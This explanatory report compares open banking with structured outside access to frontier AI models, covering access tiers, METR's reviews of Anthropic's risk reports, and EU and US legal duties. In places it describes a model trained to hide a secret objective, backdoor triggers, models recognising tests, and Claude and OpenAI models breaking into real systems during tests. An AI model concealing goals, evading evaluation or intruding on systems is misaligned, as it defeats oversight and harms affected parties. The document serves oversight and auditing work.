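# Lessons from open banking for giving outside researchers access to frontier AI models

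## What are open banking and structured access to AI models?

Open banking lets authorised outside firms read a customer's bank account data, or start payments from the account, at the customer's request. It began as private practice in the United States in the early 2000s. European Union law required banks to allow it from 2018, the United Kingdom did the same in parallel, and Australia followed in 2020. By 2024, about 95 jurisdictions had a policy of this kind, according to *Opening doors to open finance* (Eroglu, Cornelli and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

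Structured access is an arrangement in which the company that trained an AI model lets outsiders use or study it through a controlled interface, while keeping the model on its own computers. It started as a voluntary practice, and the company decided who got access.

In both cases, a powerful company holds something outsiders need, either to compete with the company or to check its work, and they get access through an interface that the company itself builds and runs.

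### How a budgeting app gets into a bank account

Suppose a customer has a current account at one bank and a credit card at another, and installs an app that shows all her spending on one screen. The app needs her balances and transactions, and the older way to get them is screen scraping. She types her online banking username and password into the app. The app, or more often an aggregator working for it (a firm such as Plaid, which connects many apps to many banks), stores these details. Its software then logs in to the bank's ordinary website as her and copies the figures from the page. A budget goes out of date within days, so the software repeats this for as long as the password works.

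She gets her budget without the bank's cooperation. The Australian Treasury's discussion paper *Screen scraping* (2023) describes the risks to her. Her login gives access to far more than the app needs, and it can let the scraper act on the account as well as read it. She may not know how to end the arrangement. Australian banks generally forbid customers to share login details. If money goes missing and the bank can prove that her sharing contributed to the loss, she may lose her right to a refund under the country's payments code. As of 2023, the Treasury knew of no reported large-scale breach at a scraping firm, so some of the danger was still hypothetical.

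Lux and Zhao (2025) point out in *Open Banking*, a Georgetown University study, that scraping appeals to an app's owner because the firm can choose which data to collect, how to use them and how long to keep them, without a contract with the bank. But the connection breaks easily. Someone has to rewrite the script when the bank redesigns a page, and a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, can stop the scraper altogether. The bank gains very little, and its systems carry the load of constant automated logins, often without its staff knowing who is behind them. Even so, Lux and Zhao cite a 2020 industry estimate that 60 to 85 million Americans used services that relied on scraping.

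Software engineers had faced the same problem outside banking. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), a technical standard for the internet, lists what goes wrong when people give their passwords to other firms' applications. A break-in at any one application exposes the password and everything it protects. Users cannot limit what an application sees or for how long, and they can cut off one application only by changing the password, which cuts off all the others too. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string of characters that represents a specific permission with a set lifetime.

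The bank also needs an API, or application programming interface: a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another. With both in place, the budgeting app connects like this:

1. The customer taps a button to add her bank, and the app sends her to the bank's own login page.
2. She logs in there, so the app never sees her password, and approves a particular request, for instance to read the transactions on her current account.
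3. The bank sends her back to the app with a code that records her approval.
4. The app presents the code to the bank, proves its own identity and receives an access token.
5. Each time the app wants data, it sends the token to the bank's API. The bank checks that the token is valid and covers the request, then returns the figures in a fixed format.
6. When the token expires, the app may be able to exchange a second credential, called a refresh token, for a new one.

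She can now cut off the budgeting app without disconnecting her accounting software. The app's owner has a connection that keeps working when the bank redesigns its website. Eroglu and colleagues note that the bank keeps control of authentication, monitoring and access.

That last gain for the bank also makes the app dependent on it. A scraper needed only the customer's password, but an API user needs a working interface from a bank that may well offer its own budgeting tool. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) saw bad incentives on both sides. It wrote in *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024) that banks may restrict data or refuse to share them to protect their market position, and that outside firms may collect more than their service requires. Lux and Zhao report that bankers also complain about paying to build the interface and carrying liability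 for data that have left their control. The customer still has to trust the app, because a token limits what data the app can fetch but not what the firm does with them afterwards.

### The bank holds data that its rivals need

Open banking lets bank customers take their data elsewhere. Without it, a customer's bank can see when her salary arrives, when her rent goes out and how often she runs into overdraft, but a rival that would like to lend to her cannot. Open banking tries to break a loop described by Eroglu and colleagues, in which large institutions use their data to improve their services, the services bring in more data, and the data entrench the institutions further.

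*Data Sharing and Open Data for Banks* (2014), a report the British government commissioned from the Open Data Institute and Fingleton Associates, made the case for open banking in Britain. It drew on conversations with 28 organisations, including small-business lenders, accounting software firms, comparison services and banks. Firms that wanted account data were getting it by screen scraping, asking customers to download files, or typing in the figures. They found these methods expensive, hard to use and limited, and almost all wanted APIs.

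The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK competition regulator, made the idea an obligation, but on narrower grounds than the usual account of banks hoarding data suggests. According to its *Retail banking market investigation* (2016), lack of access to financial and transaction data was a barrier in one market, lending to small businesses. A business's own bank knows its payment history, so it can judge the risk of default and price a loan better than other lenders can. The CMA found no strong evidence that such advantages kept competitors out of other retail banking markets.

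The CMA found that only 3% of personal customers switched banks in a year, although switching would have saved them an average of £92 a year. It nonetheless judged that, of all the measures it had considered, an open API standard had "the greatest potential to transform competition". With a customer's consent, a comparison service could read their transactions and tell them which account would suit them best. The British remedy therefore aimed to let competitors in and encourage customers to switch, with access to data only a means to those ends.

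### What there is to open in an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, answer a medical question and draft a letter. The developer is the company that trains and controls the model.

Most people use such a model by typing something and reading the reply. A tester who can do only this has black-box access, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as sending queries through an external interface and observing the outputs, with no view of the internals. White-box access lets a tester inspect those internals, and grey-box access lies in between. A developer could also open three things to outsiders besides questions and answers.

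**Weights** are the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. Researchers can also use them to study how the model arrives at an answer. For example, a researcher could give the model true and false statements that it classifies correctly, and look for a pattern of internal activity that separates the two. If the "false" pattern then appeared while the model was assuring a user that something was true, that would be some evidence of deception rather than honest error, which the model's replies alone could not distinguish.

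**Logs** are records of what people asked a model and what it did, including its written reasoning and its use of other software if the developer keeps these. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that intermediate reasoning can reveal capabilities and risks that final outputs do not. For example, a model might work out the full answer to a question about a dangerous pathogen in its reasoning, then decline to give it. Someone who read the log would see that the model knew the answer, but someone who saw only the refusal would conclude that the model was safe on this point, and might think it did not know.

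**Fine-tuning access** is permission to train the model further on one's own data, with or without seeing the weights. It lets an outsider test how easily further training can undo the model's safeguards. Fine-tuning can teach a model something its developer deliberately left out, and an evaluator could measure how many examples and how much money that takes.

### Where structured access came from

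At the start of the 2020s, developers argued about whether to publish their models or withhold them. Anyone can study a published model, but they can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Withholding a model prevents outsiders from checking it. Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, proposed a middle option, which he called structured access.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) bases its argument on the fact that a model is both information and a tool. People can inspect and copy the model as a file, and they can also use it to do things. Partial disclosure works for facts, such as those in medical records, because some can be released and others withheld, but it does not work for know-how, because no amount of disclosure lets a user do only the good things. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried that its replies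 were often offensive. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, which then let them use it without restriction.

Shevlane's remedy was to let people use a model without giving them the information behind it. The model stays on the developer's servers, and users reach it through an interface. The developer sets rules on who may use the model and for what, and prevents users from getting around those rules by altering or rebuilding it. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was an early example. Approved users used it through an API, and OpenAI banned uses such as spam, monitored activity and could cut off people who broke the rules.

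Unlike open banking, which restrained banks, structured access as described so far restrains users. It also limits outside scrutiny, because researchers can't freely examine a model they can't download. Shevlane suggested several ways to recover that scrutiny. A researcher could upload an analysis tool, which the developer would run on the model before sending back the results. Trusted researchers could get deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help others copy the model. Outsiders could fine-tune the model remotely, with the developer vetting each change. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a shorter piece by Shevlane, added special logins for researchers and access to snapshots of the model from earlier in its training. It remained unclear how much of a model's internals a developer could show before an attacker learned enough to steal it.

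Shevlane raised the obvious objection that structured access concentrates power in the developer, which has products to sell and may answer to no one for its choices. He replied that the developer need not keep control over access. An independent body could make the decisions, or the law could set standards. Governments could require developers to allow "some minimum level of access" for external researchers who run interpretability tests, meaning tests of how a model's internals produce its behaviour. The shorter piece said more broadly that governments could require that outsiders be able to study models deployed at scale. This is an early form of the mandate that open banking suggests, but it takes up only about a sentence in each text, and Shevlane left the working details for later.

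*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) examined structured access from the perspective of universities, which cannot match industry's computing power and so depend on industry's models for much of what they might study. It recommended standardised protocols for granting access to different systems. It also raised the problem of how to keep access programmes from favouring researchers and institutions that already have an advantage. Any scheme with an approval step will face this problem.

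### Three kinds of outsider

An external evaluator is an organisation that tests a model, usually for dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards or misalignment (a tendency to pursue aims its developer did not intend). The tests often inform decisions about release. Companies increasingly cite the results to persuade governments and others that a model is safe enough, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), although limited access often makes the results less rigorous.

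Independent researchers choose their own questions rather than helping a company decide when to launch a model. A social scientist studying how a model treats speakers of different dialects, for example, may ask a question that nobody at the company had thought of or would want answered. Such researchers need time and the freedom to publish, perhaps more than deep access to the model's internals.

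Government inspectors examine a model under a public authority's legal powers, so they can demand access that evaluators and researchers have to request. Banks had such inspectors long before open banking. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority were already supervising banks in 2013. Open banking added a right of access for private firms that the banks had not chosen and often did not want. A right of access to AI companies for evaluators and researchers would be of the same type.

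A legal right of access may not be enough to make access usable in practice. By 2023 Australia's official data-sharing system covered banks holding nearly all household deposits, and it spared customers from giving away their passwords. Yet the Australian Treasury found that many businesses entitled to use the system were still scraping, which means logging in with a customer's password to copy the data. Businesses had told an earlier government review that scraping was cheaper and easier to set up, and that they had doubts about the quality of the official data.

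## How much access do outside evaluators and researchers get today?

Developers mostly decide which outsiders may examine a frontier model and how closely. As of late 2026, access varies widely. A team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has access inside Anthropic much like an employee's. Other evaluators have had about a week with an unreleased model. Academics without a special arrangement use the same API as any paying customer, though the developer may cover some of the cost.

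### A scale for comparing access

In January 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* offered a common way to describe these arrangements. Its taxonomy covers what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the evaluator has. It combines these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

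| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries before release, with the model's written reasoning; copies saved during training; a version without training to refuse harmful requests; the option to switch safety filters off | Topics in the training data and topics left out; the standing instructions given to the model; brief statements about internal tests; a list of safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days |
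| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its words, log-probabilities, and the safety filters' verdicts | Adds tool settings and a detailed description of the developer's own testing methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds a full view of the model's internal activity and the ability to change it, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator specifies, and direct access to the filters | Adds a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, and the rules on which employees can reach the model | More than 20 business days |

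Log-probabilities measure how likely a model is to produce each possible next piece of text. Suppose a model would give a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely that answer is without having to see it first.

The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for releases with a large jump in capability. AL3 might suit a model whose release depends on the test results. In the authors' reading, the levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The 20 business days also come from that code.

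The access developers gave did not fit neatly into the scale's levels. Developers had at various times let outsiders fine-tune models or see log-probabilities, which belong to AL2. But external evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's 2025 models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, well short of the time required even for AL1. No developer appeared to have allowed more than 20 business days, and no external evaluator had tried white-box methods on a model whose weights the developer had not released. These findings rest on published accounts, and private arrangements may have given outsiders more access.

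The taxonomy also leaves out whether evaluators may publish their findings. In METR's work with Anthropic, permission to publish has changed from one review to the next.

### What researchers said they needed

Independent researchers often need different access than evaluators do. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers to find out what access their work required. They sorted access into five kinds: prompting a model and collecting its outputs, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying those internals, and getting background material such as training data.

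Lack of suitable access led researchers to drop some projects on behaviour that only the most capable systems show. Others could show that a model had some ability but could not explain why, because they did not know how the developer had built or trained it.

In 2023, the ordinary API was enough for many evaluations because most of them measured behaviour. The interviewees thought it important to move beyond measuring behaviour. Interpretability research needed the deepest access, often including the ability to change a model's internals as well as look at them. For example, a researcher who finds an internal pattern that seems to accompany lying can suppress it and see whether the lying stops. The interviewees agreed that mature methods of this kind would be especially valuable for judging safety, but disagreed about how attainable they were.

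Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API" for sufficiently trusted researchers. It would offer fine-tuning, more control over the model's outputs and a view of the scores behind them, and more information about how the developer made the model. It would also keep old versions available after newer ones came out, so that researchers could repeat earlier experiments. It would include families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. For example, a researcher testing whether fine-tuning causes an unwanted behavior needs the same model with and without fine-tuning.

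Academic access programmes have been much more modest. In 2025, OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gave successful applicants credits for the ordinary API, up to $1,000 in OpenAI's case. Credits let researchers run more queries but do not give them access to training data, internal activity or model families. Each company also chooses the recipients, so the concern in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* about favouring researchers who already have an advantage applies here too.

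These programmes also differ from pre-release testing in timing. A researcher who starts after launch cannot influence the decision to release the model, but may have months to work. The released model may be enough for a social scientist studying how it treats different dialects, provided the developer does not change or withdraw it during the study.

### Who has tested what, and on what terms

Pre-release tests are often short. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. A week is long enough for an evaluator to run its existing tests and catch obvious problems, but usually too short to design new tests or rerun failed ones. Apollo found little deception in Sonnet 4.5 but was concerned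 that the model might have recognised it was being tested. Full transcripts of the developer's own tests can help an evaluator judge whether that has happened.

OpenAI also let METR evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, before releasing it in November 2025 (METR, 2025). In one of METR's evaluations that year, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an attestation helps an evaluator interpret its own results, but only if the evaluator trusts the company's statement.

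Government testers have sometimes had more access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety filters and details of how the safeguards worked and their known weaknesses. The testers could then target likely weak points instead of guessing.

Besides testing models, METR has reviewed a developer's own argument that its models are safe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic supplied an unredacted draft and internal documents, answered written questions and made staff available for interviews. METR agreed with the conclusion. In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, also unredacted (METR, 2026). Its main disagreement was over how likely Anthropic's alignment tests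 were to detect a problem if there was one.

METR (2026) found more serious faults in a further review, published in May. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

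Between these reviews, METR ran a broader exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assessing the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month. According to METR's summary, which Backlist reposted, the companies let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but none had editorial control. METR stated that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

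The terms were less favourable when METR reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) in October 2026, focusing on the section on misalignment. Anthropic had published the report in August with redactions. It based its case in that section on eight claims, including that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company did not know about, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder or more occasional kinds.

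Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards and alignment training. That is not very reassuring, since capabilities keep growing. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

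The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would probably trust the monitoring too much, and could not check the examples to see why METR disagreed.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after receiving its comments. But if Anthropic had used its veto, the public might never have learned what the reviewers thought.

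METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, followed different rules. Anthropic provided extensive non-public data as well as the private report. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

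Anthropic had by then gone further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, for the French technology site Clubic, that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The consultancy Accenture is also due to provide embedded evaluators. Unlike testers with a week of API access, such evaluators can, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and speak directly to employees.

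Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that OpenAI was also expanding its work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

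### Does deeper access find more?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) makes the best-known argument for deeper access. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so the result of a black-box test depends heavily on which prompts the tester thinks of. If a model behaves well unless a message contains one particular string of characters, a tester who does not know the string could ask questions for years and never trigger the bad behaviour.

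An evaluator with white-box access can use gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output, to search for inputs that break the safeguards. The evaluator can also alter the model's internal activity directly, or fine-tune the model to see what it can do once it stops refusing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reports that researchers have used such methods on models with public weights to find dangerous capabilities that questioning the models had missed. There is less evidence for closed models because developers have rarely let outsiders use these methods on them. Even with white-box access, an evaluator can still miss a problem.

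In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran something closer to a direct test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to have a secret aim. Developers often train models using a reward model, an automated grader that scores answers. The researchers invented a list of flaws in such graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit these flaws and to hide that it was doing so.

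Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. Three of them had its weights and training data, and all three uncovered the objective using a mix of interpretability tools, prompting and searches through the training data. The fourth team could only query the model through an API and did not find it.

This result is consistent with the argument for deeper access, but four teams are too few to establish it. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail for some other reason, such as less skill or worse luck, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the API. The experiment also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the data, because the successful teams had both. The data may have mattered a great deal, since they included made-up documents describing the graders' flaws. A real developer's training data would be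 far larger and might contain no such clues.

The exercise is still useful evidence that an audit can find a hidden aim. To measure what each kind of access adds, someone would need to repeat it with many teams and several models, giving some teams only the weights and others only the data.

METR's own experience supports this. In a June progress report, METR (2026) wrote that deeper access had let it put limits on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR has an interest in getting more access, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would be, but METR is also well placed to know which caveats it could drop.

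Access can help even before the evaluator has read anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic staff found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search that followed, which covered roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

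### Why developers hold back

Deeper access makes models easier to steal, which worries developers. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out part of the internal structure of a commercial model. Someone who could see activations and gradients might reconstruct more of it, perhaps even some of the weights. Supporters of wider access answer that structured access can cover many white-box tools, or that evaluators can work on the developer's premises. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes the remaining risk at AL2 as small and the level as "clearly within reach" of frontier developers. It is more cautious about AL3, and some of the privacy-preserving tools that might make AL3 safer are still too slow or cumbersome to use reliably at scale.

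A related fear is misuse, because an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities wants the version of a model least likely to refuse, and an attacker would want the same version. The paper's suggested remedies include accounts that expire, permissions limited to the task, and records of everything the evaluator does.

Non-disclosure agreements don't prevent accidents like the four incidents that Anthropic described, which all happened in tests built by the same evaluation partner. Claude was supposed to be in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, and it was running without the safeguards that released models have. Properly isolating test systems and having someone watch the tests as they run help guard against such mistakes.

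Privacy matters most for logs of real use, which may contain people's medical questions or a company's unpublished plans. Capability tests mostly avoid the problem because the evaluator writes the prompts, and the AL1 to AL3 scale does not cover users' conversations. The problem is harder to avoid for researchers studying how a model behaves with the public. Removing names would help, but a long conversation can still identify someone.

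A more practical objection is that access takes staff time. Engineers have to set it up and answer questions, often in the busy weeks before a launch. A longer test may delay the release, or the developer may keep changing the model during the test, so that the results no longer describe the final product. A single contact person and standard terms would save some of this effort. Developers could also make up for a short test by sharing more from the start, such as log-probabilities, which let an evaluator reach firm results with fewer samples. More documents would help less, because an evaluator with only a week has little time to read them.

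Trade secrets affect what evaluators may publish as well as what they see. Anthropic cites details of its computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information, and notes that other material could help malicious actors. Its solution is to show this information to evaluators, who then give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the terms "verifying" and "auditing" suit the field in its present state. An auditor needs a settled method and a clear claim to check, and research on loss of control over AI has neither. Cotra therefore wants the evidence about risk to be public, because standards cannot develop from judgments that outsiders cannot examine.

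## What do AI laws already require developers to open?

The laws that apply to frontier models mostly require developers to publish documents. The European Commission can also inspect a model, and from 2028 Illinois will make large developers hire an auditor. But none of the laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois gives independent researchers a right to study a model without its developer's consent.

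"Access" can refer to four different duties, and a bank in a country with open banking has all of them. It publishes its accounts, pays a firm to audit them, lets its supervisor inspect its books, and connects to outside firms it did not choose. AI developers have some of the same duties:

| Duty | Who gets to look | Who chooses them | Where the law requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The public, or an agency that receives reports | Nobody has to | EU, California, New York, Illinois |
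| Audit | A firm the developer hires | The developer, within rules on independence | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Inspection | Officials, or experts working for them | The state | EU, with fines since August 2026 |
| Researcher access | Researchers with questions of their own | Someone other than the developer | None of these |

A social scientist studying how a model treats different dialects would still need the developer's permission for any access beyond the ordinary product, even if the developer had published everything the law requires, passed its audit and admitted every inspector.

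### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's 2024 AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules for these companies through its AI Office.

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that the Act requires developers to draw up, and any further information it needs to judge whether they comply. A scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to make such a request for the panel's own work. *Conditions for granting access to the received documentation or information* (2025), a set of Commission rules, allows only the panel member leading the inquiry and appointed contributors to read the reply, for a limited time.

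Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about how a developer trained a model and what the model can do. But documents give only the developer's account. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, either to check compliance when the documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risks. These are risks from the most capable models that could spread widely and do serious harm, for example to public health or security. A formal alert from the scientific panel can prompt such an investigation but is not required. The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

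The article mentions APIs, source code and other "appropriate technical means". The Commission defined these further in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July. The Commission can ask for the weights, access to the infrastructure hosting the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. That would be parity, which means giving outsiders access as good as that of a named group, here the company's own staff. The developer must not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum connection speeds.

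If the AI Office suspected that a model hides a dangerous ability whenever it recognises a test, its inspectors could demand the weights and search the model's internal activity for signs of this. They could also make the developer switch off any logging of their work, so that the company could not learn their methods and train the next model to pass. On paper, this access is at least as deep as METR's employee-like access at Anthropic, and it does not depend on the company's goodwill.

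The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, choosing them from the scientific panel or through an open call. When judging their independence, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the past 12 months. Considering contracts may be awkward, since the organisations with the most practice testing frontier models got much of it by working with developers. Still, a recent contract does not automatically rule an expert out. Developers can object to an appointment but cannot veto it.

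An appointed expert is more like an inspector than an independent researcher. The Commission sets the purpose of the evaluation, and the expert must keep sensitive information confidential. An expert who noticed something interesting but unrelated to that purpose would have no right under these rules to pursue or publish it.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include refusing access and supplying incomplete or misleading information. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. It normally has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years plus any time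 spent in court.

### The first test of these powers

The Commission has started with documents. In October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about break-ins by their models during tests. These were the three incidents Anthropic had disclosed in July and a breach by OpenAI's models of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

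Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published two days later. So the Commission had not yet used its power to inspect a model in these cases, and nobody knows how well the July rules would work against a company that resisted.

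Lawyers have also contested whether the Act applies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The outcome could also affect outside access. If the exemption covers models still in internal testing, the Commission may struggle to inspect a model before its release, when the findings could still influence whether the company releases it.

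### What the EU's code of practice adds

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate models that pose systemic risks. The detailed provisions on outside evaluators are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted with industry and other groups. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a Commission page, describes the code as voluntary but adequate for helping developers meet their obligations. A developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies.

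Companies that sign the code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), promise to have qualified external evaluators test their general-purpose AI (GPAI) models for systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. The evaluators should get suitable access, information and computing power, and usually at least 20 business days. Suitable access may include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

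The chapter does not specify when an evaluator needs the deeper kinds of access, and the AL1 to AL3 scale is one attempt to do so. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that "appropriate" can mean current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A developer and an evaluator could therefore both cite the code but disagree about whether the evaluator should see the model's internals.

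A developer can skip external evaluation in two situations. In the first, the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must either have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment, and the developer must know it well and have no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must then meet three conditions:

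- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The test applies to each risk separately. Suppose a company releases a cheaper model that is worse than its predecessor at biology but better at breaking into computers. The company could skip outside testing for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. A new flagship model will usually beat the old one on many benchmarks, so this exception should matter more for smaller releases, as long as developers don't interpret the allowance for small gains too broadly.

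The second exception is easier to abuse. It applies when a developer searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, proper information security and a willingness to protect trade secrets. The developer judges whether they qualify. If it appoints nobody, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable, but it may still go ahead. The exception has a fair purpose, because there may be few qualified evaluators for some risks, but a company could also use it by setting the bar too high.

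The AI Office can do some checking because signatories must send it a report before putting a model on the market. The report must include the results of relevant tests, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and a description of the access that external evaluators received. The AI Office could use these descriptions to compare developers.

The code comes closest to researcher access in its rules for models already on the market. Signatories promise to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable released version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the models' written reasoning where it is available. They must publish their criteria for assessing applications, so evaluators can apply without being invited. They may not train their models on the evaluators' tests without the evaluators' permission.

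The company also may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who publish what they find, if they meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately misusing users' confidential data. It can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days. These terms are better for the evaluator than the ones METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October, because Anthropic could have vetoed that review.

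But the developer still writes the criteria, picks the evaluators and decides how many to admit, and the provision gives rejected applicants no appeal. The "similarly safe" exception applies here too. The access is also meant for monitoring systemic risks, of which the code specifies four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers have to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, so a study of how a model treats dialects might qualify, but a researcher could not count on it. EU lawmakers had a stronger precedent in the Digital Services Act, which gives vetted researchers a right to data from large online platforms.

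### Disclosure in California and New York, audits in Illinois

The three American state laws put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An equally capable model trained with fewer operations would fall outside that definition.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Developers must disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a model's risks, but a company that used none would only have to say so.

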